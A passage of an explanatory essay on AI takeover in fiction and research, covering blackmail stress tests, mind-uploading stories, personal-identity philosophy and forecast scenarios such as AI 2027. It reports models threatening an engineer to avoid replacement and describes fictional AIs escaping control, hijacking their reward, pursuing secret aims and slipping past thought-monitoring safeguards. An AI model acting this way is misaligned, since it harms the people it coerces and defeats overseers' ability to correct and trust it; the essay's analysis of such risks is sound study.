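The set-up was also contrived. The emails gave the model both a motive for blackmail and the means, because the man about to replace it was also the man with a secret. If a scenario leaves few other ways to avoid replacement, a high rate of blackmail partly reflects the scenario's design. Nor can the rate be read as the frequency of blackmail in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model blackmails in half of such situations but that they arise in only 1 of 10 million working sessions. Most companies would never see a case, but there would be 50 a day across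 a billion daily sessions.

Stress tests are useful because they show how something fails. Engineers load a bridge far beyond normal traffic for this reason, without claiming that such heavy lorries cross it every day. The blackmail experiments are good evidence that the models' training had not ruled out threats, but weaker evidence about why a model makes threats.

A model might threaten the engineer to preserve itself, or because being replaced would prevent it from finishing its task. It might also be continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a secret affair mentioned early on is bound to come out later. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in 2026. Changing one email at a time can help separate these possibilities. If a model makes threats in 40 of 100 runs when it faces replacement and in 38 of 100 when it doesn't, self-preservation explains very little. If it makes threats in only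 2 of 100 runs when it doesn't face replacement, the prospect of replacement clearly matters, though a model following a plot might also react to it.

### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a month after Anthropic's study came out. They compare research on scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with the attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and never set out a strong theory of what they were testing.

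These charges apply to the blackmail experiments to different degrees. The word "blackmail" suggests a person who wants something and deliberately frightens someone to get it. A model's message may be a threat regardless of what produced it, and a real engineer would have reason to fear it, but it is an inference that the model wants anything. The charge of anecdote applies most strongly to single transcripts, which newspapers often print. It is less fair to a study that tests 16 models, although many runs of one scenario still test only one situation.

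The demand for theory is the most useful part of the criticism. Blackmail is not an obvious example of scheming, because the model has to reveal its threat to the engineer, even if it hides its conduct from the company. A researcher who expects scheming should say beforehand what the model will conceal, from whom, and what result would count against the idea. Summerfield and colleagues recommend steps to make the research more rigorous and don't argue for dropping it.

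Unlike the blackmail experiments, which were set in an invented office, the break-in at Hugging Face a year later involved a real company. But an agent can break into a system without demanding anything, so the episode is only weak evidence that agents would threaten a person to achieve a goal.

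## Uploading as the end of the story

Colossus has to keep its missiles armed and its cameras running because people who live outside a machine can always try to disarm it. A machine that runs people's minds on its own hardware doesn't need to threaten them, because they can't do anything without its help. It supplies the ground they stand on, the friends they talk to and the processor that does their thinking. The machine's makers and the uploaded people's relatives outside can't switch it off without killing everyone in it.

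A machine can also easily persuade people to upload, because uploading looks like a rescue from death. Suppose a dying woman has a month to live and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the uploaded person would be her. If the machine offers her 1,000 years, she can expect 100 years on average instead of a month. On these invented figures, a healthy woman who expects another 50 years would also gain. If the promised life is long enough, an offer designed for the dying therefore tempts everyone who trusts the promise and expects to enjoy those years.

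Characters who turn out to be wrong about uploading usually have no body to go back to. Writers differ mainly in how their characters come to be uploaded.

### Moved without being asked

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, nobody gets a choice about being uploaded. Lawrence, a computer scientist, builds a machine called Prime Intellect and binds it to Asimov's Three Laws. The machine learns to alter matter directly, through a quirk of quantum physics, and soon finds a sick old woman named Caroline whose heart has stopped after a drug overdose. The First Law forbids it to let her die, so it saves her, meanwhile locking Lawrence out of its controls. Then it moves the whole human race into a simulated world called Cyberspace, where nobody can die and people can have almost anything they ask for.

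In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Lawrence explains nearly 600 years later that the machine made this Change on its own initiative and against his wishes. It also shut down about 400 worlds with alien life, because their inhabitants might one day have harmed humans and Lawrence's definition of "human" excluded them.

Caroline hates Cyberspace and spends most of a year reaching Lawrence's island to tell him so. He can still read the machine's controls, though he can't change them, and he shows her a number for each action it might take. The number is the harm from acting divided by the harm from not acting, as measured under the Three Laws. When it falls below 1, Prime Intellect has to act. The number for reversing the Change was once 37. It dropped to about 12 when Caroline drove another woman, AnneMarie, insane, and it is 4.6 when she and Lawrence talk.

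AnneMarie has become what science fiction readers call a wirehead, a person who stimulates the pleasure centres of her own brain and does nothing else. Caroline tells the machine that such people are dead to the world, and that everyone will eventually join them. As with a request repeated until someone says yes, a small chance adds up over time. If each person had a 0.1% chance of becoming a wirehead each year, 45% would have done so after 600 years and over 99% after 5,000. Counting wireheads as dead, the Change would then have caused more deaths than it prevented. The number falls to 1.12 as Caroline talks, and to 1.002 when Lawrence says that he agrees. He then orders the machine to stimulate his pleasure centre. The number drops to 0.999, and Cyberspace collapses.

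Caroline's argument assumes that the yearly risk never falls to zero for anyone. Some people might never be tempted, and then the total would level off. But she has found a gap in a rule against death. A machine can't apply the rule until it has decided what counts as a living person, and Prime Intellect has only rough guidelines for that. It considers someone human if they started out in a human body and still have desires for it to satisfy. Caroline objects that this is circular, since the Laws require the machine to serve humans and the machine defines humans as whoever it serves.

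Lawrence had warned Caroline that there weren't enough resources to undo the Change. The two wake up in an empty world, apparently mortal again, but in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams allows that they may still be inside Cyberspace. On that reading, the machine has learned that people need some hardship and is providing it, so Lawrence and Caroline would be happier but no freer than before.

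### Persuaded, or led by small steps

Unlike Prime Intellect, CelestAI has to get each person to agree, and Iceman's novella follows that process across the whole world. Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens* (rough Latin for "heaven is terrifying"), one of the best-known stories by other writers in the same setting, follows one person through it. Síofra, a middle-aged woman, falls in love with the pony game and has to decide whether to emigrate to it permanently. She wonders whether she can understand what that means, and whether she can trust the machine explaining it to her.

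The persuasion starts gently. Celestia pronounces Síofra's unusual name correctly the first time, and one evening tells her to go to bed. Readers who commented on the opening chapters disagreed about whether to worry. One found it disturbing that the game knew how to say Síofra's name, while another asked whether games weren't supposed to work like that. A third called Celestia "So manipulative and not", which fits, because the advice is good for Síofra and also makes her trust Celestia more. Another reader thought the story added something missing from the original by showing how an ordinary player becomes involved enough to think of leaving Earth.

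The man in Richard Ngo's short story "The Gentle Romance" never has to make so large a decision until the end. He is a lonely programmer who doesn't even want an AI assistant in his augmented reality glasses, because he shudders at the thought of it judging him. He turns it on only because it is annoying to have a different AI in every app. As Ngo, in *The Gentle Romance*, tells it (2025), he then moves from one improvement to the next, usually to fix a fault in the last:

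- The assistant starts sending him images, which he can read faster than words, and he becomes better at talking to people.
- He has too much information to think about, so he installs a service that predicts what he would conclude after longer reflection. He calls it his meta-self, and sends it to meetings.
- Some of its phrases sound alien, so he buys a brain scanner to make it more like him.
- He runs copies of parts of his mind on remote computers, then worries about shutting them down. A surgical implant lets him keep their memories.
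- His brain has become the slowest part of him. He and his wife, Elena, lie down together in hospital, their bodies fall into a final sleep, and he barely feels the change.

Later the two of them merge into one mind, which joins a larger group mind. Nobody in the story suffers for this. The meta-self helps him make friends and prompts him to ask Elena on a first date. Built-in safeguards make him check every edit to his memory, and billions of people keep their bodies. Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has people, or what they have become, make the major decisions. The story therefore isn't clearly about an AI takeover, although the man merges with the machine more fully than any of CelestAI's ponies do.

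One exchange near the beginning makes the happy ending harder to judge. The assistant predicts that he will live in virtual worlds and look back on his present self with love. He laughs, but in the last lines he does just that. The assistant knows him well and advises him every day, so it could have caused the change rather than only foreseen it, and the story gives no way to tell. When he first saw the images, he asked whether they might contain subliminal messages, but he went home and tried them anyway.

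### The upload as the servant

All these machines want their uploads to have a good life, but in "Lena" (2021), a short story by the pseudonymous writer qntm, the people who run the machine want labour from the upload. The story is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first computer file to run as a human mind, a scan of the neuroscience researcher Miguel Acevedo. The title refers to a photograph of a woman, which engineers used for decades as a standard test image.

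The scan leaves Acevedo alive. At first he can control who uses his copies, but he loses this right in court, and companies run huge numbers of them. Every copy wakes up cheerful and curious about which experiment it is taking part in, because that was his mood on the day of the scan. Operators then use standard techniques to make the copy cooperate and put it to work on tasks such as driving vehicles or running kitchen machines. Under heavy workloads, a copy becomes seriously mentally ill within a year or two, so they start a fresh one. Acevedo comes to see the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted.

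In "Lena", humans are still in charge, so there is no AI takeover. A mind that someone else can copy, restart and deceive is useful to whoever owns the hardware. The uploads in the other stories are just as vulnerable, and they live well only because the machine running them happens to want them to.

### Whether the uploaded person survives

If uploading kills people, CelestAI has killed almost every human, with their consent. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with an imaginary machine that transports people to Mars. It records the state of every cell in a traveller's body while destroying the body, and a second machine on Mars builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy remembers stepping into the machine on Earth and thinks it has travelled.

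Parfit then imagined a newer model that leaves the original body intact. The traveller walks out of the booth on Earth and can talk to his copy on Mars, but he learns that the scan has damaged his heart and that he will die in a few days. Few people in his position would feel that they were going to survive as the copy. Yet the older machine would have made exactly the same copy. If the copy isn't the traveller while he is still alive, it is hard to see how killing him sooner could turn it into him. This is the copy objection, and it applies to any method that reads a brain and builds something new from the data.

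People who think the traveller survives usually hold that a person is a continuing mind. Parfit called two stages of a life psychologically connected if they are directly linked, for example by a memory or by an intention carried out later. Two consecutive days are strongly connected if they share at least half as many of these links as consecutive days do in nearly every normal life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. An old man may remember nothing of being five, but he is continuous with the five-year-old because each day is strongly connected to the next.

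Continuity alone can't establish that a copy is the same person as the original, because a mind could continue in two copies, and two people can't both be identical to one. A common fix is to say that a person survives only if just one person continues their mind. Parfit instead thought that psychological connectedness and continuity were what mattered, whether or not the result was the same person, so being destroyed and copied was about as good as ordinary survival.

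David Chalmers compared methods of uploading in *The Singularity* (2010), including one in which a surgeon replaces 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems wrong to say that he dies in any particular month, so he should still be there after 100 months, when nothing of the old brain remains. One weakness of this argument is that many small changes can add up to a large one even if nobody can say when it happened. The argument also puts no limit on how fast the replacement happens. If 100 months are safe, 100 minutes might be too, and at some speed the operation looks just like destroying the brain and starting a copy. Chalmers was unsure about destructive uploading, but said he would happily upload gradually if the alternative was an increasingly slow biological brain.

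Ngo's man faces this choice, though he doesn't replace his neurons one at a time. He adds computing parts around his brain until it is only a small component, then lets it die. If those parts were already him, losing the brain is like losing a little brain tissue in a stroke, but if they were only copies of him, he dies in hospital and they go on without him. He barely feels the transition, but that doesn't prove that he survived, since a copy would report the same.

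The table shows what each view implies about the four stories.

| View | Prime Intellect | CelestAI | Ngo's couple | Acevedo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a living human brain | Everyone dies at once | Each upload is a death | Both die in hospital | He survives the scan, and the copies are not him |
| A person is a continuing mind with no rival copy | Everyone survives | Each person survives | They survive the hospital, but perhaps not the merger | He survives the scan, and the copies are not him |
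| Continuity matters, even without identity (Parfit) | Little is lost | Little is lost | Little is lost in hospital, but links to the early years weaken | He has reason to care about every copy's future as his own |
| A computer can't be conscious | Everyone dies and nobody replaces them | The same, one by one | The same | The copies can't suffer |

Williams's novel complicates the first view. In *Technical Background*, Williams explains that he assumed the universe is a big computer. If so, people were already computations before the Change, and Prime Intellect only moved a running program to another part of the machine.

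A reader who isn't sure which view is right can still judge the stories by weighing the risk. If CelestAI uploads 8 billion people and there is a 10% chance that the procedure kills them all, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. About 60 million people die every year, so that is roughly 13 years of ordinary deaths. Someone who cared only about the expected number of deaths could therefore favour uploading despite serious doubts. But many people would refuse to accept a 10% chance of everyone dying at once, even if the average outcome were better.

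### Whether the life would be worth having

Suppose everyone survives uploading and enjoys the life that follows. Robert Nozick questioned in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether enjoyment is enough. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things such as write a novel, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought somebody floating in a tank was hardly any kind of person at all.

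His objection fits a wirehead well but the other uploads less well. Síofra would really talk to the other ponies, who have minds of their own, and Ngo's man lives with his wife and friends. But their worlds adjust themselves to suit them. Caroline says that to be human she needs something to fight, and Williams supports her by recalling card counters he knew in the casinos. They were so good that they had nothing left to learn, and they could hardly hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He also points out that a hunter who breaks a good spear has to make another, whereas Prime Intellect is a tool that never breaks and leaves nobody anything to make. Williams admits that he didn't really agree with this gloomy conclusion when he wrote the novel, which was one reason he never tried very hard to publish it.

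Nozick relied on his readers to share his reaction to the tank. Felipe De Brigard suspected that they might be rejecting it only because they didn't want to leave the life they knew, and in 2010 he published a test that reversed the choice. He asked American students to imagine an official telling them that they had been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or go back to their real lives.

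| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security jail | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Many people stayed even when they knew nothing bad about the real world, which suggests that they didn't care above all about reality. Pleasure doesn't seem to have been their only concern either, because many turned down Monaco. De Brigard concluded that many of them preferred whatever life they already had. The groups were small, though, and students who stayed may have been thinking of the parents and friends they would lose by leaving.

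Dan Weijers followed this up in 2014. When he gave students a version of Nozick's original choice, 84% refused to plug in. He then described a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine and half outside it, so that neither was clearly his normal life. This time, 55% thought the machine would be best for him. Some of the difference may be because people judge more coolly for a stranger than for themselves. But together the two studies make it hard to treat refusing the machine as proof that people value reality above everything else.

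They also make it hard to trust the contented uploads, because someone who prefers the familiar will hesitate before uploading and refuse to come back afterwards, whichever life is better. Ngo's man never hesitates for long, because at every step he compares the next improvement with last year's life rather than the one he started from. When the group mind briefly separates him from the others, he finds it strange and lonely to be by himself, and wonders how he put up with it for so many years.

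### Heaven or horror

*MLP*, an essay on the pony cartoon and its fans, describes readers of *Friendship is Optimal* as about evenly divided between those who see a utopia and those who see a particularly horrifying dystopia. This is an impression, since the essay gives no count. The reaction it calls typical is that the pony world would be hell but still better than ours, which combines both views.

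Readers who would like to upload can point out that the ponies are healthy, have friends who suit them and never die. CelestAI satisfies each pony's values, which for many include being challenged, so they needn't end up as bored as Caroline. *MLP* praises the original cartoon for similar reasons, as a utopia that people would want to live in. The cartoon's characters open shops, overcome their fears and get better at things over several years. And since everyone on Earth would otherwise die, these readers can accept a good deal of manipulation.

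The horrified readers may grant all this and still object that nobody could have held out against CelestAI for long, that she destroyed whole species that didn't fit her definition of a human, and that the people who uploaded may simply be dead. A pony's happiness doesn't resolve any of these objections. It doesn't even prove that the person would have wanted that kind of happiness, because CelestAI can alter a pony's values once the pony consents, as she did with Lars.

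### How far away the machine is

Readers don't have to make this choice soon. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, divides brain emulation into recording how living neurons behave, mapping how they connect, and building a model that works the same way. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the brains of only a few small animals, including a worm and the fruit fly. The adult fly map, published in 2024, covers about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many.

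Size alone is a serious obstacle. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so images of it at the same resolution would fill well over a billion one-terabyte drives. Software traces the neurons, but people still have to correct its work, which for the fly took about 33 person-years. Better AI could cut that work sharply, so any forecast of a date is unreliable.

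A map of the brain's wiring is also not enough to reproduce a mind. Biologists published the wiring of the worm, which has just 302 neurons, in 1986, and nobody has yet turned it into a program that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not fully how strongly they affect each other or how the connections change with experience. A simplified model of the fly's brain correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and start the fly feeding, which is impressive but still far from reproducing a particular fly with its own memories.

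The mapping method resembles the one in Iceman's story because it works on a dead brain. A machine cuts the brain into extremely thin slices and photographs them with an electron microscope. Ngo's gentler method would require reading and writing the activity of individual neurons throughout a living brain. The implant that Neuralink first put into a patient in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

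## How researchers write takeover stories to test their arguments

Nobody can run an AI takeover as an experiment, so researchers who think one could happen have written scenarios instead. A scenario is a concrete, dated account of how events could unfold. The researchers ask critics where it stops being believable. They call a short scenario a vignette.

Suppose a researcher claims that an AI system could take control of a hospital through its work on the surgery schedule. In her first draft, the system threatens to cancel every operation unless the managers let it run the payroll too. A nurse who reads the draft objects that the staff would go back to scheduling on a whiteboard within hours. The researcher can now add that the hospital laid off everyone who could schedule by hand, or she can drop the threat and have the managers hand over the payroll to save money. Either way, her claim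 about a clever machine now depends on a decision that the hospital could make differently.

If she can't write one version that survives such objections, she has good reason to doubt the claim. A version that survives gives her at least one concrete example of the claim, though she still doesn't know how likely it is. The objections also tend to be about the weakest step, which here is the moment when the staff could still go back to the whiteboard. She also has to decide what people would do once they noticed the problem, which she could leave out of an abstract argument.

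Some philosophers defend fiction on similar grounds. Catherine Elgin, in "Fiction as Thought Experiment" (2014), compares it with laboratory work. A chemist purifies a sample because impurities would hide the property she wants to study, and a novelist can simplify a situation so that readers notice something they would miss in ordinary life. Noël Carroll pointed out in "The Wheel of Virtue" (2002) that philosophers rely on invented cases themselves, so they can't dismiss novels just because the events never happened. Parfit's trip to Mars and Nozick's experience machine are very short stories of this kind. They test ideas, such as what people mean by survival, and a reader can judge them just by thinking about them. A takeover scenario also has to describe companies, governments and software accurately, so it needs critics who know about them.

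Writing a scenario down can also show that people who seem to disagree have been imagining different events. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which AI systems could safely design their own successors. Suggestions ranged from better protection against hacking to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because the members had different scenarios in mind. An AI might become much better at what it does today but stay inside computers, it might run factories full of robots, or it might think in ways no human could follow, and each possibility calls for different precautions.

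### Drafting, criticism and revision

AI Impacts, a small research organisation, turned this kind of writing into a procedure in its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). Participants draft a vignette, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat the last two steps until few complaints remain. The organisers wanted to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions. They applied this to hopeful views as well as predictions of extinction, so someone who expects governments to step in has to write a story in which they do. They also hoped to develop better intuitions, notice recurring themes, cover a wider range of possible futures, and build a collection that others could use.

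The organisers held a two-day online workshop in June 2021. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) told people that they didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, and that they could come just to criticise. His sample objections include "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and the question of why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Like the nurse's objection, both are about what people would do and require no knowledge of programming.

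Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described the workshop in an interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He and some other participants wrote timelines that started in the present. Many others described a day in an invented character's life in, say, 2035, perhaps with an AI husband. Such a story can show what living in a future would be like, but it leaves out how the world got there, so critics have no sequence of events to challenge.

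The procedure ends when critics stop objecting, which is weak evidence that the story is realistic, because they may be tired or share the writer's assumptions. AI Impacts also had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, so a collection with twenty takeovers and two happy endings might only reflect what its writers worry about.

A comment from Kokotajlo also led to a few added lines of dialogue in *A Friendly Face*, in the chapter where MegaAI's directors argue at their retreat. Readers are likely to wonder here why people who can see the danger don't act, so the story depends heavily on what the directors say. In one exchange, the finance chief asks the chief executive which of the two he would fire if he had to choose, the finance chief or Friendlyface. The chief executive laughs uneasily and says he would fire the finance chief, since any clerk could do the job with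 Friendlyface's help. A director who objects too strongly could easily be replaced, which makes the board's passivity easier to believe.

### Writing forwards from the present

Kokotajlo's own draft from the workshop grew into "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He contrasted this with how most stories are written, where the writer starts from an ending and arranges events to reach it. D. F. Jones, for example, needs Colossus to control the missiles, so his President hands them over at the start of the novel. A writer who works forwards has to ask whether a president would do that, and may end up with a different story.

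Kokotajlo found the work humbling. He had to make up many details, and at several points he found his own story implausible but couldn't think of anything better. He also came across questions he would otherwise have missed. Once he assumed huge numbers of people were talking to chatbots, he realised they would ask the chatbots about their feelings. Companies might then train the chatbots to give dull official answers, and users might demand more personality.

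Much of what Kokotajlo predicted held up well. He foresaw models that reason step by step before answering, American limits on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his mistakes. He expected the chip limits in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both arrived in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not appear. Very few people had published such histories, so luck is a less likely explanation for his success than if hundreds had, but this is still the record of one forecaster over a few years. He had meant to continue until machines matched human intelligence but "chickened out", as he admitted when he and Lifland introduced their next scenario, so his success concerns only the years before any takeover.

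The forward method can miss the most likely future even if every step in it is sensible. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI law will pass next year. Without the law, three outcomes would be equally likely the year after, while with it, one outcome would have a 90% chance. If she always picks the likelier event, she writes a story without a law, which has a 20% chance of coming true (a third of 60%). The most likely story with a law has a 36% chance (90% of 40%), but she never gets to it. She can reduce the problem by exploring several branches before choosing one, but this takes much more work.

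### Four takeovers compared

Four later stories, published between 2022 and 2025, all have at least one version that ends with AI systems in control, but their writers had different purposes.

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern tries to imagine a very fast takeover using only effects already known from machine learning. One version has notes linking events in the story to research papers. A researcher starts a training run, keeping it just small enough to avoid a reporting rule, and goes out to the bars. During the night, through unusual luck, the model, HQU, becomes far more capable than anyone expected. It then reads an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy, after Microsoft's cartoon paperclip, and notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own.

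HQU puts the chance that it is Clippy at 0.001%. But Clippy could seize the computers that calculate its reward and set the reward as high as it liked. If that would bring more than 100,000 times the usual reward, even a 1 in 100,000 chance is worth acting on. HQU begins to act slightly more like Clippy, takes this as evidence that it is Clippy, and becomes more confident. It also considers whether it might be one of several other fictional AIs, including one with almost the same name as CelestAI. It soon escapes from the company's control and buys computing power with stolen money.

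The notes can show that each effect is real on a small scale, but not that the effects would combine in this way. The most doubtful step is HQU's decision, because a trained model does not necessarily pursue reward for its own sake.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says that "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) is not a forecast. He calls the story his worst nightmare, and he doesn't expect progress to be as fast or as hard to control as it is in the story. In it, a company uses its models to build better models until the staff can no longer follow their reasoning. One model secretly develops aims of its own. It gains power through a war and a disease, and only a small part of humanity survives, in the AI's care.

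Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. More than 100 people, including dozens of experts, commented on it. The writers also held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played a president, a company boss or an AI and decided what to do as events unfolded. Kokotajlo estimates that five people worked on the scenario full time for more than half a year, compared with about two months at half time for "What 2026 Looks Like".

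The games helped reveal how people might respond. In one, the players had their advanced AI systems build a reliable lie detector, which the writers had not thought of. The American and Chinese leaders could then agree to question each other's officials every day, which made a treaty much easier to enforce. But the president also used the device to test the loyalty of the people around him. Many failed, which led to a coup and then a countercoup. While writing an earlier scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo had similarly noticed that companies falling behind in a race would have a new reason to call for safety rules.

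In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research, in competition with a Chinese rival. Its staff find signs that their most advanced system is working against them, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. The committee carries on in the "race" ending and stops in the "slowdown" ending. In the race ending, most people die within hours, and robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for study or possible revival. This is a form of uploading, though without the consent that CelestAI asks for.

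The writers wrote the race version without choosing its ending in advance. They wrote the slowdown version afterwards because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so it was partly planned from its ending. The slowdown isn't an AI takeover, because people still make the decisions, but it isn't very happy either, since a small group ends up with control of the AI and enormous power.

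Careful forecasting helps least with events like the committee's vote. The writers could extend trends in computing power for years, but they had no trend from which to predict how a handful of frightened people would vote. Politics was similarly hard to predict. An early draft had California pass an AI safety bill that never became law. The writers also asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 presidential election, but nobody knew, so they put in their best guess.

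Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the fourth story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, secretly causes an epidemic, and people give AI systems more computing power to look for cures. As Conitzer explains, Sable's thoughts drift into something like a foreign language with its own concepts, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts miss them. A human could have planned its later actions, presumably to make the story easier to follow and believe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, much as anyone can predict that the best chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play.

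| Story | Purpose | Starting assumptions | Turning point | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy | Imagine a sudden takeover using known effects | A lucky model with internet access and nobody watching | The model suspects that it is the AI in a story | The AI takes over |
| Clymer | Describe a nightmare, not a forecast | Very fast progress, with AI building AI | A model pursues its own aims in secret | A few people survive in the AI's care |
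| *AI 2027* | Predict as accurately as possible | AI speeds up AI research during a race with China | A committee votes on whether to keep using a suspect AI | Near-extinction, or a small group in control |
| Sable | Illustrate the argument of the book | An AI whose reasoning people can't easily read | Its thoughts get past the safeguards | Everyone dies |

An objection that damages one of these stories may hardly affect another. If HQU's luck is very improbable, Gwern can reply that he only wanted to show a possible route. The same complaint about a step in *AI 2027* would count against it, because *AI 2027* presents its story as roughly what to expect. Yudkowsky and Soares can give up almost any event in Sable's story and say that a cleverer machine would have found another way, which makes their conclusion hard to test through the story. A critic would have to attack something that every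 route needs, such as the assumption that the AI has aims of its own that conflict with human survival.

These writers give less space to useful service than the older fiction does. *AI 2027* opens with an assistant that can order a burrito, but the system that takes over works mainly on AI research inside the company that built it. Customers' dependence matters much less than that of a few managers who fear losing a race. In three of the four stories, few people are left alive to coerce, and the AI has no one to keep contented. *A Friendly Face* is therefore unusual among researchers' scenarios, which examine the slow route to takeover, through millions of satisfied customers, less thoroughly than the fast route through a single laboratory.

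### How *AI 2027* has fared

Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neural science and a well-known critic of the AI industry, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Kokotajlo answers such criticism by saying that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would happen. He asked the blogger Scott Alexander to rewrite the text several times to make it more engaging, but says the events were the team's best guess. Readers can check the story's dates and numbers, though not its writers' motives. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vaguer claims would have been more likely to come true, but that specific ones are worth working out even when each is unlikely.

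In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, the AI Futures Project graded its own work by estimating how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. As a rough example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. That took about six months instead of two, so the company's value grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

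| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged the results within each category, such as computing power or revenue and valuation, and then combined the category averages. When they counted every prediction separately, the results were higher, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They preferred the lower figure so that one subject wouldn't dominate the grade.

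METR estimates how long a coding task, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, a model can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the writers' model implied for *AI 2027*, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published graph showed, which contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies scored badly mainly because the writers had revised their estimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project explains that a METR study published after *AI 2027* led them to think AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

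The graders judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on track. As predicted, companies advertised personal assistants that could book a trip, but few people used them, while coding agents took off. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) came to a similar view of agents. Other predictions were easy, since some passages about training methods were already true when the scenario appeared. One doubtful prediction was that models in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023 and 2024 unless a user prompted them to. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself MechaHitler, and the graders couldn't settle how much its users had prompted this.

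Grading a scenario's pace makes it possible to revise its dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing humans during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of that pace, the same period would run from about 32 to 51 months after April 2025, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The writers then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

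These dates have kept moving. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. One of the graders wrote in a comment at Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February.

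A grade below 100% is less of a failure than it looks, because the writers already thought events would probably be slower than in their story. They said 2027 was the single most likely year for AI that matches human abilities, but their median dates were somewhat later. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared other forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and people with excellent records in political forecasting had all expected too little. Company leaders were almost the only group that had expected too much, and only slightly.

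The grade for 2025 covers revenue, benchmarks and products, so it doesn't test the prediction of a takeover. Someone who expected AI to remain obedient for ever could have predicted the same figures. If a reader gave the race ending a 10% chance and a peaceful outcome 90%, and both stories made the events of 2025 equally likely, the reader should still give the race ending 10% after seeing those events, however accurate the scenario was. The grade is evidence about how soon the dangerous part might come, if it comes, and about whether the writers understand the industry. Evidence about whether AI would turn against people would have to come from other work, such as studies of whether models hide their aims.

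Rival scenarios could supply a fairer test than the writers' own grades. One sceptic published *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he looked forward to being proved right and realised that it wouldn't count unless his predictions were public. He predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The prediction about self-improvement may be hard to score. Conitzer points out that AI already speeds up the making of new models while people do some of the steps, and it is unclear whether that counts. The AI Futures Project held a contest for other scenarios, but it drew only about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo thought poor.

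### Stories in plans and catalogues

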